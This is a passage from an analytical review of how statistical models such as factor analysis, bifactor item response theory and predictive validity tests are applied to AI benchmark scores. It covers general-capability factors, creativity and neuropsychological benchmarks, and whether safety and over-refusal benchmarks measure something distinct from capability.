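*Challenges and opportunities of psychological aging research* calls a person's age a "carrier variable", because it rises along with many processes without explaining any of them. Release date similarly doesn't produce a benchmark score by itself, but newer models are usually trained with more computation, better data and better methods. Adjusting for date therefore also removes the real progress that these brought about.

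*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the capability of 757 models and finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date. Squaring this gives 0.77, so adjusting the capability ranks for release date would remove about three-quarters of their variance.

Suppose a new model scores 80% on every benchmark, a model from two years earlier scores 40%, and both are exactly average for their release dates. Adjusting for release date gives both a score of zero. The new model can do far more, but the adjusted scores measure only how each model compares with others released around the same time.

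Adjusting for release date is right for somebody choosing among current models, who does not benefit from knowing that they all beat the models of two years ago. Zhu suggests comparing models within one release window for this purpose. The adjustment also makes sense for a researcher who wants to know whether a benchmark distinguishes between models of the same generation. It would be wrong for measuring progress, or for judging whether a model has become capable enough to be dangerous, because both depend on everything the model can do.

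Adjusting for size can cause the intermediate outcome problem that biologists face when they correct brain weight for body size. For example, a cheaper training method might let a developer afford a larger model. If the extra size adds 10 points to the model's scores, but the method lowers scores by 2 points at any given size, then adopting the method raises scores by 8 points. An analysis that adjusts for size would instead show a 2-point drop. *Not always towards the null* shows that adjusting for an intermediate step can bias an estimated effect in any direction, and even reverse it.

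The same problem limits what Kearns's analysis can show about the general factor. Kearns treats size as a cause of capabilities. The general factor would correlate with size if larger models were more capable in general, but also if it were only a proxy for size, so the correlation alone does not show which explanation is right. Comparing models of equal size is more informative, and the average correlation of 0.48 that remains after Kearns's adjustment suggests that such models still differ in something broad.

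To isolate the effect of scale, a study also has to hold other differences between models constant. Ho and colleagues did this by comparing models within the same family, which share algorithms and training data but differ in training computation. Their main analysis had only three families with suitable data, each with about five models.

Model size and release date partly explain the same differences in benchmark scores, but adjusting for one does not replace adjusting for the other. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) identifies them as the two main predictors of benchmark performance. A general factor that remains after adjusting for date could still reflect size, because developers often release small and large models at the same time. If it remains after adjusting for size, it could reflect newer training methods. Kearns adjusted only for size and Krakauer only for date. Adjusting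 for both is difficult for the most capable models because their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

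## Models fitted to individual questions

Most of the studies described so far analysed total scores, which count a model's correct answers but do not show which questions it got right. Models with nearly equal totals can get completely different questions right. On Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench Hard task with 250 yes-or-no questions, the models BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma score 49% and 51%. BgGPT was right on all 122 questions with the answer "yes" and wrong on all 128 with the answer "no", while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse, evidently because each model gave the same answer every time.

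These records come from *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which also describes a less extreme pair. A variant of Phi-3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 3,253 and 3,239 of 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard questions correctly, a difference of 14. Only Phi was right on 1,086 questions and only DeepSeek on 1,072, so exactly one of them was right on 2,158. With these totals, that number could have been as low as 14, and it would have been about 2,830 if their successes had been unrelated. The two models therefore have much less in common than one would guess from their totals.

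### The bifactor model

Item response theory, a set of methods from psychological testing, models the probability of each single answer. In its bifactor model, a model's chance of answering correctly rises with its general ability and with one ability specific to the benchmark that the question belongs to. It falls with the question's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = a × g + c × s − b

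Here g is the general ability and s is the specific ability for that benchmark. Each question has its own difficulty b, loading a on the general factor, and loading c on the specific factor. The curve has the same shape as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which allows for only one ability. The structure resembles Sewall Wright's analysis of hen bones, with questions in place of bones and benchmarks in place of the head, wing and leg.

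The model assumes that the general and specific abilities are uncorrelated. It also assumes local independence, meaning that among AI models with the same abilities, getting one question right does not change the probability of getting another right.

A small example shows the differences that total scores can hide. Suppose two benchmarks each contain equal numbers of general and specialised questions, all with b = 0. General questions have loadings of a = 1.5 and c = 0.5, and specialised questions have loadings of a = 0.5 and c = 1.5. Abilities are scaled so that the average is 0. Model A has a general ability of 1 and specific abilities of 0. Model B has a general ability of 0 and a specific ability of 1 on both benchmarks.

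| | General questions | Specialised questions | Total on each benchmark | Expected total on a third benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82% | 62% | 72% | 72% |
| Model B | 62% | 82% | 72% | 50% |

The last column assumes a third benchmark of the same design, on which both models have average specific ability. Only A's strength carries over to it. We can predict this from the models' answers to individual questions, but not from their two totals.

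The totals become more informative with more benchmarks, though they never settle the question completely. If all abilities follow standard bell curves, a profile like A's is only 1.6 times as likely as one like B's with two benchmarks, but 12 times as likely with six, because B would need to be unusually good at six unrelated things.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues applied the bifactor model to over 4,000 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and compared it with five alternatives. The data contain nearly 88 million answers to about 20,700 questions from six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (loosely structured reasoning in several steps) and BIG-Bench Hard.

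Fitting every question at once would have taken too much computation, so the researchers drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark 400 times and fitted all six structures to each draw. They also tested how well each structure predicted held-back answers. The AUC in the table is the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A lower RMSEA means a better fit.

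| Structure | What it assumes | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One factor | A single ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six abilities with any correlations | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability and six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
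| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the specific abilities may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Six independent factors predict answers as well as the bifactor model does, although they leave out general ability. They can do so because the analysis estimates each factor from a model's other answers on the same benchmark, and general ability affects those answers too. Independent factors can therefore predict a GPQA answer well while wrongly implying that MATH and GPQA scores are unrelated. The evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks, which independent factors fit worst, and not from the AUC.

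The two low AUC values are harder to explain. The correlated-factor structure includes the hierarchical one as a special case and has only nine more parameters for the relations among its factors, so it should predict about equally well. With thousands of models, nine extra parameters should not cause enough overfitting to explain the low values, although Hardy and colleagues warn that flexible structures overfit. Difficulty in estimating the factor scores is at least as plausible an explanation as overfitting.

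Even the bifactor model fits poorly by some measures. Its median Tucker–Lewis index is 0.78, well below the usual cutoff of 0.95, but Hardy and colleagues say that researchers calibrated such cutoffs on much smaller datasets.

Once the general factor accounts for the shared variation, a small set of questions can measure little that is specific to most of the benchmarks. The specific factors for IFEval and MATH have median reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62, but those for the other four lie between 0.25 and 0.29. For MMLU-Pro, reliability falls from 0.69 with independent factors to 0.29 in the bifactor model. The full benchmarks would give more reliable values because they have many more questions than each draw.

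### Size, tuning and the top of the leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each ability changes with model size, while adjusting for how developers had tuned the models and who had submitted them. The slopes are on the scale of the abilities and apply to a tenfold increase in parameters:

| Factor | Slope | Reliability of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
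| MATH Level 5 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 |

The reliability is slope² / (slope² + variance of the slope across draws of questions). For the general factor, a reliability of 0.97 means that the slope typically varies by about 0.18 around 1.05. For MMLU-Pro, the slope varies by about 0.45 around 0.52, so knowledge probably benefits from size beyond the general factor, but how much depends heavily on the questions. A slope that is consistently close to zero still gets a low reliability, so the low values for GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard are not a sign of erratic results.

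Larger models can still score higher on GPQA because their general ability is higher, but the part of GPQA performance that the general factor leaves unexplained does not grow noticeably with size. For MuSR, Hardy and colleagues describe a small negative effect of size in their discussion but report a small positive one in their table. The reliability of 0.07 is too low to support either sign.

Instruction following is linked to tuning instead. Models that use a chat template, a fixed format for separating the user's text from the model's, score 1.82 higher on the IFEval factor, with a reliability of 0.99. They also score 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor, with a reliability of only 0.47. Hardy and colleagues interpret the lower score as a possible trade-off between following instructions and flexible reasoning. Developers chose which models to tune, so comparing finished models cannot show that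 tuning caused the differences.

Ranking models by the general factor changes the top of the leaderboard most. The new ranking has a correlation of 0.86 with the original, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stay there. But of the roughly 43 models in the top 1%, only one stays there. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the highest positions are very sensitive to noise.

If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.86 would leave about half of the top 1% in place, so ordinary random noise would not cause this much change. The leading entries probably share something that counts for less in the general factor. It may be tuning for instructions and mathematics, which make up a third of the leaderboard's average. The general-factor scores also draw on each model's size, tuning and contributor, so they partly reflect what is typical of similar models. The original ranking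 may be more useful to someone who needs a model that follows instructions.

### What the fit owes to flexibility

A structure with many parameters can fit well even if its groups are meaningless. To check for this, Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions among the six benchmarks and fitted the structures again. The comparative fit index below is 0 for a structure that fits no better than assuming no correlations, and 1 for a perfect fit.

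| Structure | Index with the real benchmarks | Index with random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| One factor | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Correlated factors | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The one-factor model ignores the groups, so shuffling them doesn't change its fit. The bifactor model's advantage over it is 0.083 with the real benchmarks and 0.037 with random groups, so flexibility accounts for almost half of the improvement. On RMSEA, which penalises extra parameters more, the advantage falls from 0.010 to 0.001 with random groups, so almost all of it depends on the real grouping. The real benchmarks therefore have some structure of their own, but its estimated extent depends on the measure of fit. These results don't weaken the general factor, which fits equally well whatever the groups.

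### Local dependence between questions

All six structures also left persistent correlations between questions unexplained, and all underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related. Hardy and colleagues tested for local dependence, which means that the answers to questions still correlate among models with the same abilities. They did this by estimating how much the fit would improve if a given pair of questions could have its own correlation.

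Near-duplicate questions are one source of local dependence, and a habit that affects many answers is another. Suppose that models differ in a habit z with variance 1, which changes the underlying tendency to answer question j correctly by wⱼ × z. If the analysis leaves z out, questions j and k have a leftover covariance of

wⱼ × wₖ

For example, the habit could be a preference for answering "yes", with w = 0.5 for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and −0.5 for those whose correct answer is "no". The leftover covariance is then 0.25 between two questions with the same correct answer and −0.25 between two with different correct answers. BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma show this habit in an extreme form.

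Luo and colleagues found the same pattern throughout BIG-Bench Hard. Their method places models and questions on a two-dimensional map:

x = model's overall performance + question's easiness − distance between them

where x has the same role as in the bifactor equation. A model therefore does relatively well on the questions near it. Within each task, they checked whether neighbouring questions on the map had the same correct answer, on a scale from 0 (no more often than chance) to 1 (always). The result was 0.96 for yes-or-no questions, 0.89 for true-or-false questions and 0.37 for questions with lettered options.

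The way an evaluator scores answers contributes to this. In a separate experiment on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues compared two scoring methods using the same prompt. One picks the option whose full text is most probable under the model, and the other picks the most probable letter. Questions with the same correct letter clustered more under letter scoring, by 0.06 on the same scale for 17 models. A preference for certain letters cannot be the whole explanation, because when the researchers reassigned the letters, models chose the same option in 57% of cases and the same letter in 19%.

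Luo and colleagues then estimated each model's tendency to do better when a particular answer was correct, and removed its effect from the score. Phi fell from 396th to 814th of 1,348 models, and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places. It is not clear that the new ranking is better. In the four-benchmark experiment, a similar adjustment lowered the correlation between the letter-based ranking and the ranking based on option text from 0.98 to 0.88. Models may really be better at questions with certain answers, and the adjustment removes that advantage along with any habit of choosing those answers.

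In a bifactor model, a tendency to answer "yes" could show up in the BIG-Bench Hard factor, and one that affects several benchmarks could show up in the general factor. Variants of one base model may inherit the same tendencies, which adds to the problem. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for each entry's contributor, but different contributors can submit variants of the same base model.

### The criticism that bifactor models fit too easily

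Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that bifactor models of human test scores tend to overstate the general factor and absorb local dependence. They add that nobody has studied whether the same is true for language models. Bifactor models have these tendencies partly because they let the ratio between a question's general and specific loadings vary from question to question, whereas the hierarchical structure keeps it the same for all questions in a benchmark. The bifactor model therefore fits the same data at least as well, even when the hierarchical structure is the true one.

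The prediction of held-out answers is only weak evidence that the bifactor model's flexibility is needed. Needless flexibility should make these predictions worse, and the bifactor model did as well as any rival, but its AUC is only about 0.01 higher than the hierarchical structure's, and the uncertainty in each figure is about as large. The held-out answers also come from the same leaderboard with the same scoring rules, so a structure that has fitted a scoring quirk will predict them better.

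A stronger reply is that the general factor does not depend on the bifactor model. The hierarchical model also has one, and a model with only one factor reaches a comparative fit index of 0.76. The bifactor model's extra freedom mainly affects how it splits each question's variance between the general factor and the benchmark, so those splits are less certain than the existence of a large shared factor. Hardy and colleagues treat the bifactor model as a convenient way to divide up the correlations, not as a description of how abilities are organised inside a language model.

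### A stable general factor or a proxy for size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns used the same leaderboard to argue that the general factor is a proxy for model size. The stable factor that Hardy and colleagues found does not refute this, because a factor that measured only size would rise with size just as reliably.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate that model size alone explains 26% of the variance in benchmark scores, after accounting for differences in benchmark difficulty. Other differences between models could explain much of the rest, but this estimate doesn't show that those differences affect scores across many benchmarks. The correlations that remained after Kearns adjusted for size are better evidence that they do.

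The two studies also define "general" differently. Kearns used only subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, so a factor common to all of them could combine general ability with whatever is specific to that benchmark. In the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, the BIG-Bench Hard factor is weak and unrelated to model size, which suggests that Kearns's factor is mostly the general one. Together, the studies can support the claims that size predicts much of what Kearns's subtasks share and that the shared part extends to other kinds of test. Neither study shows that size fully explains what the tests share or identifies a mechanism.

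### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

A general factor should also make it possible to predict a model's performance on tasks it has not attempted. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested this with a new dataset called WILD. It contains the answers of 65 models to each of 109,564 questions, which cover 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks. The models come from 26 organisations, without the long lists of near-copies found on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

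The first principal component accounts for almost 70% of the variance, and parallel analysis supports keeping up to three components. The models range from one with half a billion parameters to large commercial systems, so differences in size and age explain part of that 70%.

Krumdick and colleagues modified the bifactor model to suit these results. Their version keeps a general ability that affects every question, but replaces the benchmark-specific abilities with a few that questions from any benchmark can share, for three abilities in total. It therefore doesn't assume that each benchmark tests a separate skill, which the shuffled groups had already made doubtful.

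In each of 20 trials, they fitted the statistical model to data from 55 AI models and tested it on the other ten. For each of those ten, an algorithm chose questions one at a time, always picking the one expected to reduce the uncertainty of the predictions most. A question is more informative when its outcome is less certain. Its information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, so a question that a model has a 90% chance of getting right provides about a third as much information as one with a 50% chance.

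After 16 questions, the predicted scores on 112 tasks the model had not attempted were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 questions, they were off by less than 6. Each task's real score came from 128 questions, so even a perfect prediction would miss by about 3 points by chance. Removing this chance error lowers the 7 points only to about 6, because it is the squares of independent errors that add up.

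The questions also differ in cost. With GPT-4o, the average question about faulty tables in one benchmark costs 60 times as much as the average question about world religions in another. When the algorithm weighed information against cost, it needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to reach an error of 7 points. Choosing the cheapest questions regardless of information worked much worse.

With few questions, the one-ability model predicted scores nearly as well as the three-ability model. The extra abilities helped more as the number of questions grew, and with 128 questions the three-ability model had a lower error on every task in the comparison. The extra abilities were especially useful for mathematics and for Qwen2-Math-7B, a specialised model whose scores were the hardest to predict. So a few questions are enough to place a language model on the general factor, but more are needed to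 measure how it departs from that factor.

The 16 questions are enough only because 55 other models had already answered all 109,564, about six million answers in total. Once that full table exists, the method saves work for each additional model. An average error of 6 or 7 points is too large to rank two models that score within a few points of each other on a task. The main analysis left out reasoning models, although a small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks found no clear loss of accuracy. Nearly all the tasks are short and have definite answers, so these results may not carry over to agents that work for hours.

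## Tests of whether a benchmark adds something the others lack

A new benchmark is worth adding to a suite if it provides information that the existing benchmarks lack. Psychologists developed two standards for judging this. Discriminant validity, set out by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske in 1959, requires that tests of different abilities correlate less with each other than tests of the same ability do. Incremental validity, proposed by Lee Sechrest in 1963, requires that a new test improve predictions beyond what existing tests allow.

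Zhu adapted both standards to benchmarks. The structural test checks whether a group of benchmarks loads on a factor of its own. The predictive test checks whether several factors, computed from the other benchmarks, predict a withheld benchmark's scores better than a single index does. The two tests gave opposite results on the same benchmarks.

### Zhu's hypotheses about economic benchmarks

Four of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's data imitate practical or paid work, and Zhu calls them the economic benchmarks. GDPval rates models on professional tasks by comparing their outputs in pairs, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests command-line tasks, τ²-Bench tests tool use in conversations with simulated customers, and τ³-Banking tests banking procedures. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific and terminal coding, long documents and instruction following.

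Zhu's coverage rule retained 421 configurations, but every main result comes from the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks:

| Hypothesis | Threshold set in advance | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| The dominant factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variance | 50.5% | Supported |
| Adjusting for date shrinks its share | A fall of at least 15 points | 14.9 points, to 59.6% | Not met |
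| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load at least 0.40 | It keeps only one factor in total | Not supported |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The 95% interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks gain | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Supported |

According to Zhu's file records, the plan predates the data capture by 59 minutes, although it was deposited publicly later. Because the thresholds were fixed in advance, Zhu could not count the observed fall of 14.9 points as a success. The fall narrowly missed the threshold, but this means little because its 95% interval, from −5.3 to 32.7 points, includes both zero and the threshold. The fall is 24.1 points when the analysis uses one row per base model instead of one per reasoning setting. Zhu had set the threshold after reading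 Kearns's thesis as showing that adjusting for size lowered a dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%, and later acknowledged that this reading was mistaken.

The evidence on factor structure is clearer. The first component accounts for 79.4% of total variance, and parallel analysis keeps one factor both before and after the date adjustment. Zhu also extracted three factors, although no rule for counting factors had recommended three, to see what a separate economic factor might look like. After the date adjustment, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, with loadings of 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1, 0.84 for GDPval, 0.54 for τ³-Banking and 0.50 for τ²-Bench.

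Even if that factor is real, "economic" may be the wrong name for it, because two benchmarks outside the economic group have higher loadings on it than two of the economic benchmarks do. Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu grouped with scientific coding, loads at 0.82, and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers, loads at 0.69.

### Predicting a benchmark from the other eleven

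For the predictive test, Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. Kearns had withheld subtasks of a single benchmark, so this was a harder kind of transfer. The procedure had four steps:

1. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. Fit the factor model and the prediction formula to four of the groups, without the withheld benchmark.
3. Predict the withheld benchmark's scores for the fifth group.
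4. Repeat until every configuration has a prediction, then compare the errors of the different methods.

Refitting the factors each time matters because factors computed from all 96 configurations would already contain information about the ones being predicted. In the results below, R² is the share of variance in the withheld scores that the predictions explain, averaged over the four economic benchmarks. The typical error is in standard deviations.

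| Information used | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.459 | 0.741 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.771 | 0.474 |
| First factor alone | 0.110 | 0.950 |
| Three factors | 0.808 | 0.433 |
| Three factors and other details of the model | 0.800 | 0.438 |

Three factors predicted better than the plain average, 0.808 to 0.771. The first factor alone did very badly, although one would expect a dominant factor to predict about as well as an average. Zhu notes that the leading direction of the factor solution is weakly determined in these data, so this result is a poor guide to how well a general factor can predict.

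The gain is small because the average already explains 77% of the variance. Some of the remaining 23% is random error and some is specific to one benchmark, and no combination of the other benchmarks can predict either part. Using three factors removes about a sixth of what the average leaves unexplained. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would reduce the typical error from 7.1 to 6.5 points.

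### Why the two tests disagree

The earlier example of twelve benchmarks, six for each of two abilities that correlate at 0.9, reproduces the disagreement. Parallel analysis would keep only one factor in it. Now withhold one benchmark and predict it from the others in an unlimited sample:

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Average of the other eleven | 0.735 |
| A separate average for each ability | 0.767 |
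| Only the six benchmarks of the other ability | 0.622 |
| Perfect knowledge of the benchmark's own ability | 0.800 |

Separating the abilities raises R² by 0.03, close to Zhu's 0.04. Two abilities that correlate at 0.9 leave very little variance for a second component, so the structural test fails. The predictive test still succeeds because even a small difference between the abilities improves prediction somewhat, and a small, consistent improvement is easy to detect when both methods predict the same models.

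Zhu attributes the disagreement partly to sample size, since 96 configurations are few for a structural test. But more configurations would probably not have changed the result. The second eigenvalue in Zhu's data is 0.91, and the cutoff from random data was 1.57. The cutoff would shrink towards 1 in a very large sample, so an eigenvalue that stayed at 0.91 would fall below it at any sample size.

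All twelve benchmarks in the example gain equally from separating the abilities, so a pass is evidence that the suite has more than one dimension, not that a particular group differs from the rest. Zhu's data fit this reading, since the average gain was larger on the eight other benchmarks (0.048) than on the economic ones (0.037).

### The economic benchmarks among the predictors

When Zhu withheld GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks stayed among the eleven predictors, so whatever the four have in common could help predict each of them. A good prediction means the remaining suite, including those three, already contains much of GDPval's information.

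Withholding all four at once would be a sharper test, as Zhu acknowledges. In the two-ability example, R² for the withheld benchmark falls from 0.767 to 0.622 when the other five benchmarks in its group are also removed. If all twelve benchmarks depended on one ability and correlated at 0.8, removing five predictors would lower R² by only about 0.01. A large fall would therefore suggest that the group shares something the rest of the suite lacks. In Zhu's data, even this test would need care, because Terminal-Bench Hard, which is closely related to an economic benchmark, would stay among the predictors.

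### The reversal with decision trees

Zhu's gain comes from ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs and discourages large weights. Elastic net, another linear method, gives almost the same gain, 0.036. But on all four economic benchmarks, random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, do worse with three factors than with the average. Squared error rises by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting, about five to six times ridge's improvement.

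The factors may still contain extra information despite the reversal. A decision tree splits the data on one input at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a weighted sum, and each training set has only about 77 configurations. If general capability is spread over three factors, the trees have to reconstruct it from those splits, whereas the average supplies it directly. The trees also predicted worse than ridge when both used only the average. Giving the trees the average and the factors together could test this explanation.

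The reversal still weakens the result, because Zhu's plan had not specified a prediction method. Zhu reports ridge because it had the lowest error with both kinds of input, a reasonable choice but one made after seeing the errors. The number of factors matters much less than the method. With ridge, the gain is positive for two, three, four and five factors, rising from 0.021 to 0.059.

### The two-test protocol and its blind spot

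Zhu recommends that anyone who builds a benchmark run both tests. The builder first adjusts all scores for release date and checks whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. The builder then withholds it and compares predictions from several factors with those from an average, using a linear method and reporting tree methods alongside. Zhu interprets the outcomes as follows:

- A benchmark that passes both tests adds a new construct.
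- One that passes only the predictive test shares some structure with the suite beyond the general index.
- One that passes neither measures the general progress of models again.

The last verdict can be badly wrong when a benchmark measures an ability that no other benchmark in the suite touches. Such a benchmark cannot form a shared factor by itself, and no combination of the others can predict it, so it fails both tests despite being the most distinctive in the suite. Zhu recognises that it needs an outside criterion. The R² can also help here. If it is low when the others are used to predict a benchmark, but repeated runs with new questions agree closely, the benchmark is measuring something the others don't.

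An outside criterion brings the test back to Sechrest's original idea, in which the new test is the predictor and not the target. If y is an outcome such as success at real work, g the general index and x the new benchmark, adding x raises R² by

(r_yx − r_yg × r_xg)² / (1 − r_xg²)

Suppose the index correlates at 0.6 with success at work and at 0.9 with the new benchmark. If the benchmark correlates at 0.54 with success, it adds nothing to the prediction, because the index alone implies that correlation. If it correlates at 0.65, adding it to the index raises the explained variance in success from 36% to 42%. So a benchmark that closely follows the general index can still be useful, but we need data on the outcome to show this.

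### NeuroCognition and its ten models

Some researchers have tried to design benchmarks that measure something other than general capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* introduces NeuroCognition, a benchmark that adapts three tests psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the model works out the missing entry in a grid of patterns. In spatial working memory, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it can rule out. In card sorting, it infers a hidden rule from feedback and must detect when the rule changes.

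The case for NeuroCognition as a new benchmark starts with the factor analysis of 156 models mentioned earlier, in which one factor accounts for 75% of total variance in ten standard benchmarks. Loadings on that factor range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. The analysis did not include NeuroCognition's own tasks. Only ten models were tested on them, far too few for a factor analysis, so the evidence about them consists of correlations.

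Across those ten models, the average NeuroCognition score correlates at 0.86 with an average of eleven standard benchmarks, so NeuroCognition as a whole largely repeats the general ranking. The image version of Raven's matrices is the best candidate for a test that measures something separate, because it correlates with the standard average at only 0.09. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so a fairly strong relation remains possible.

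The image version also correlates at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract puzzles, but this is weak evidence that both measure abstract visual reasoning. Only six models have both scores, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 31% on ARC-AGI-2 while the other five score between 5% and 10%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation calculated from the published scores falls to about 0.65, which could easily occur by chance with five models.

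The ranking may also be unusual because models have trouble reading the images. Three of the ten models score 10% to 13%, about what guessing would give on a test with eight options, while people average 81%. The researchers found that models sometimes described visual features that were not there. A low correlation with other benchmarks could therefore come from poor perception, guessing or a separate reasoning ability.

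### A creativity factor in 83 models

In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) looked for a general factor of creativity in a much larger sample. They ran 83 models on 67 published text datasets and averaged each model's scores within each of six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language, and humour. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the total variance in the six averages, with loadings between 0.87 and 0.94.

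Averaging many datasets before the analysis makes such a figure larger, because it cancels much of what is specific to each dataset. Suppose each domain contains eleven datasets and all datasets correlate equally, within and across domains. A correlation of only 0.24 between single datasets would make the domain averages correlate at 0.78, and the first component would account for 81.5% of the variance in those averages. In the full table of 67 datasets, it would account for just 25%. The averages for the six domains may thus correlate strongly even if single creativity tests have little in common.

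Beaty and colleagues also tested whether the factor was just general capability. They gave the models puzzles that require finding a rule in strings of letters from a scrambled alphabet, then removed the part of each domain score that puzzle accuracy predicts. One factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variance, so they concluded that creativity does not reduce to reasoning.

This control is too weak to support the conclusion. Puzzle scores correlate at only 0.53 with the overall creativity score, and at that correlation the formula for adjusted correlations gives a remaining share of about 76% whatever the factor consists of. A factor consisting only of general capability would leave just as large a share if the puzzles measured general capability only roughly. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, whose rank correlation with the creativity score is 0.77, would be a broader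 control. By the same formula, adjusting for the index would probably still leave a large first factor, but any error in the index would again leave some general capability in the residuals.

Campbell and Fiske's comparison is less favourable to a separate creativity factor. Two measures of the same ability would normally agree more with each other than with a measure of something else. Beaty and colleagues built a second creativity measure from five tasks that people also took, and scored answers for novelty and diversity. Across 80 models, its rank correlation with the main creativity score is 0.56, lower than the main score's 0.77 with the intelligence index. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks 14th on the main measure and last on the second. However, the second measure covers far fewer tasks and could be less reliable.

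The best evidence that the creativity score adds something comes from a separate task, in which the researchers asked models to rate 1,862 creative responses that people had already rated. Models with higher creativity scores agreed more with the human ratings (a correlation of 0.66), and a correlation of 0.34 remained after adjusting for the reasoning and knowledge tests. So the score carries some information that those tests lack, at least about how well a model judges creative work.

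In another experiment, telling 18 models to be creative instead of effective raised their scores by 1.40 standard deviations of the change, while turning on reasoning in a different set of ten models raised scores by 0.34. Scores therefore respond to a request for creativity, but this doesn't show that models differ in a creative ability separate from general capability, because an instruction could raise every model's score without changing their ranking.

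### Safety benchmarks and general capability

If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing* and proposed a check for it. They computed a general capability component for chat models, which explained about 70% of performance across benchmarks, and correlated safety scores with that component and with training computation.

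Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Ren and colleagues rightly did not treat a low correlation as proof of quality, since a benchmark full of random error would also have one.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also found, across 53 models, that safety benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For example, accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias measure that developers report, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

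The researchers also ran a predictive test on individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions that assume one shared ability with predictions that give each benchmark its own. The gain is in AUC, the chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one:

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Two on reasoning | 0.016 |
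| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two on over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Two on refusal | 0.021 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating knowledge from reasoning helps less than separating two reasoning benchmarks, so the labels don't mark a clear boundary. Refusal and over-refusal are more clearly distinct. Refusal benchmarks give credit for turning down harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks deduct it for turning down harmless ones, and models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. The shared-ability model cannot represent this inverse relation, which may explain much of the 0.062. A single tendency to refuse could produce both sets of scores, but it would still differ from general capability.

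The way evaluators score answers can also produce a separate factor. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted higher correlations about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Benchmarks that use another AI model as the grader correlated especially strongly with each other. A structural test could therefore find a "safety factor" that consists mostly of what graders reward. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring each concept by several methods, so that researchers could separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the method.

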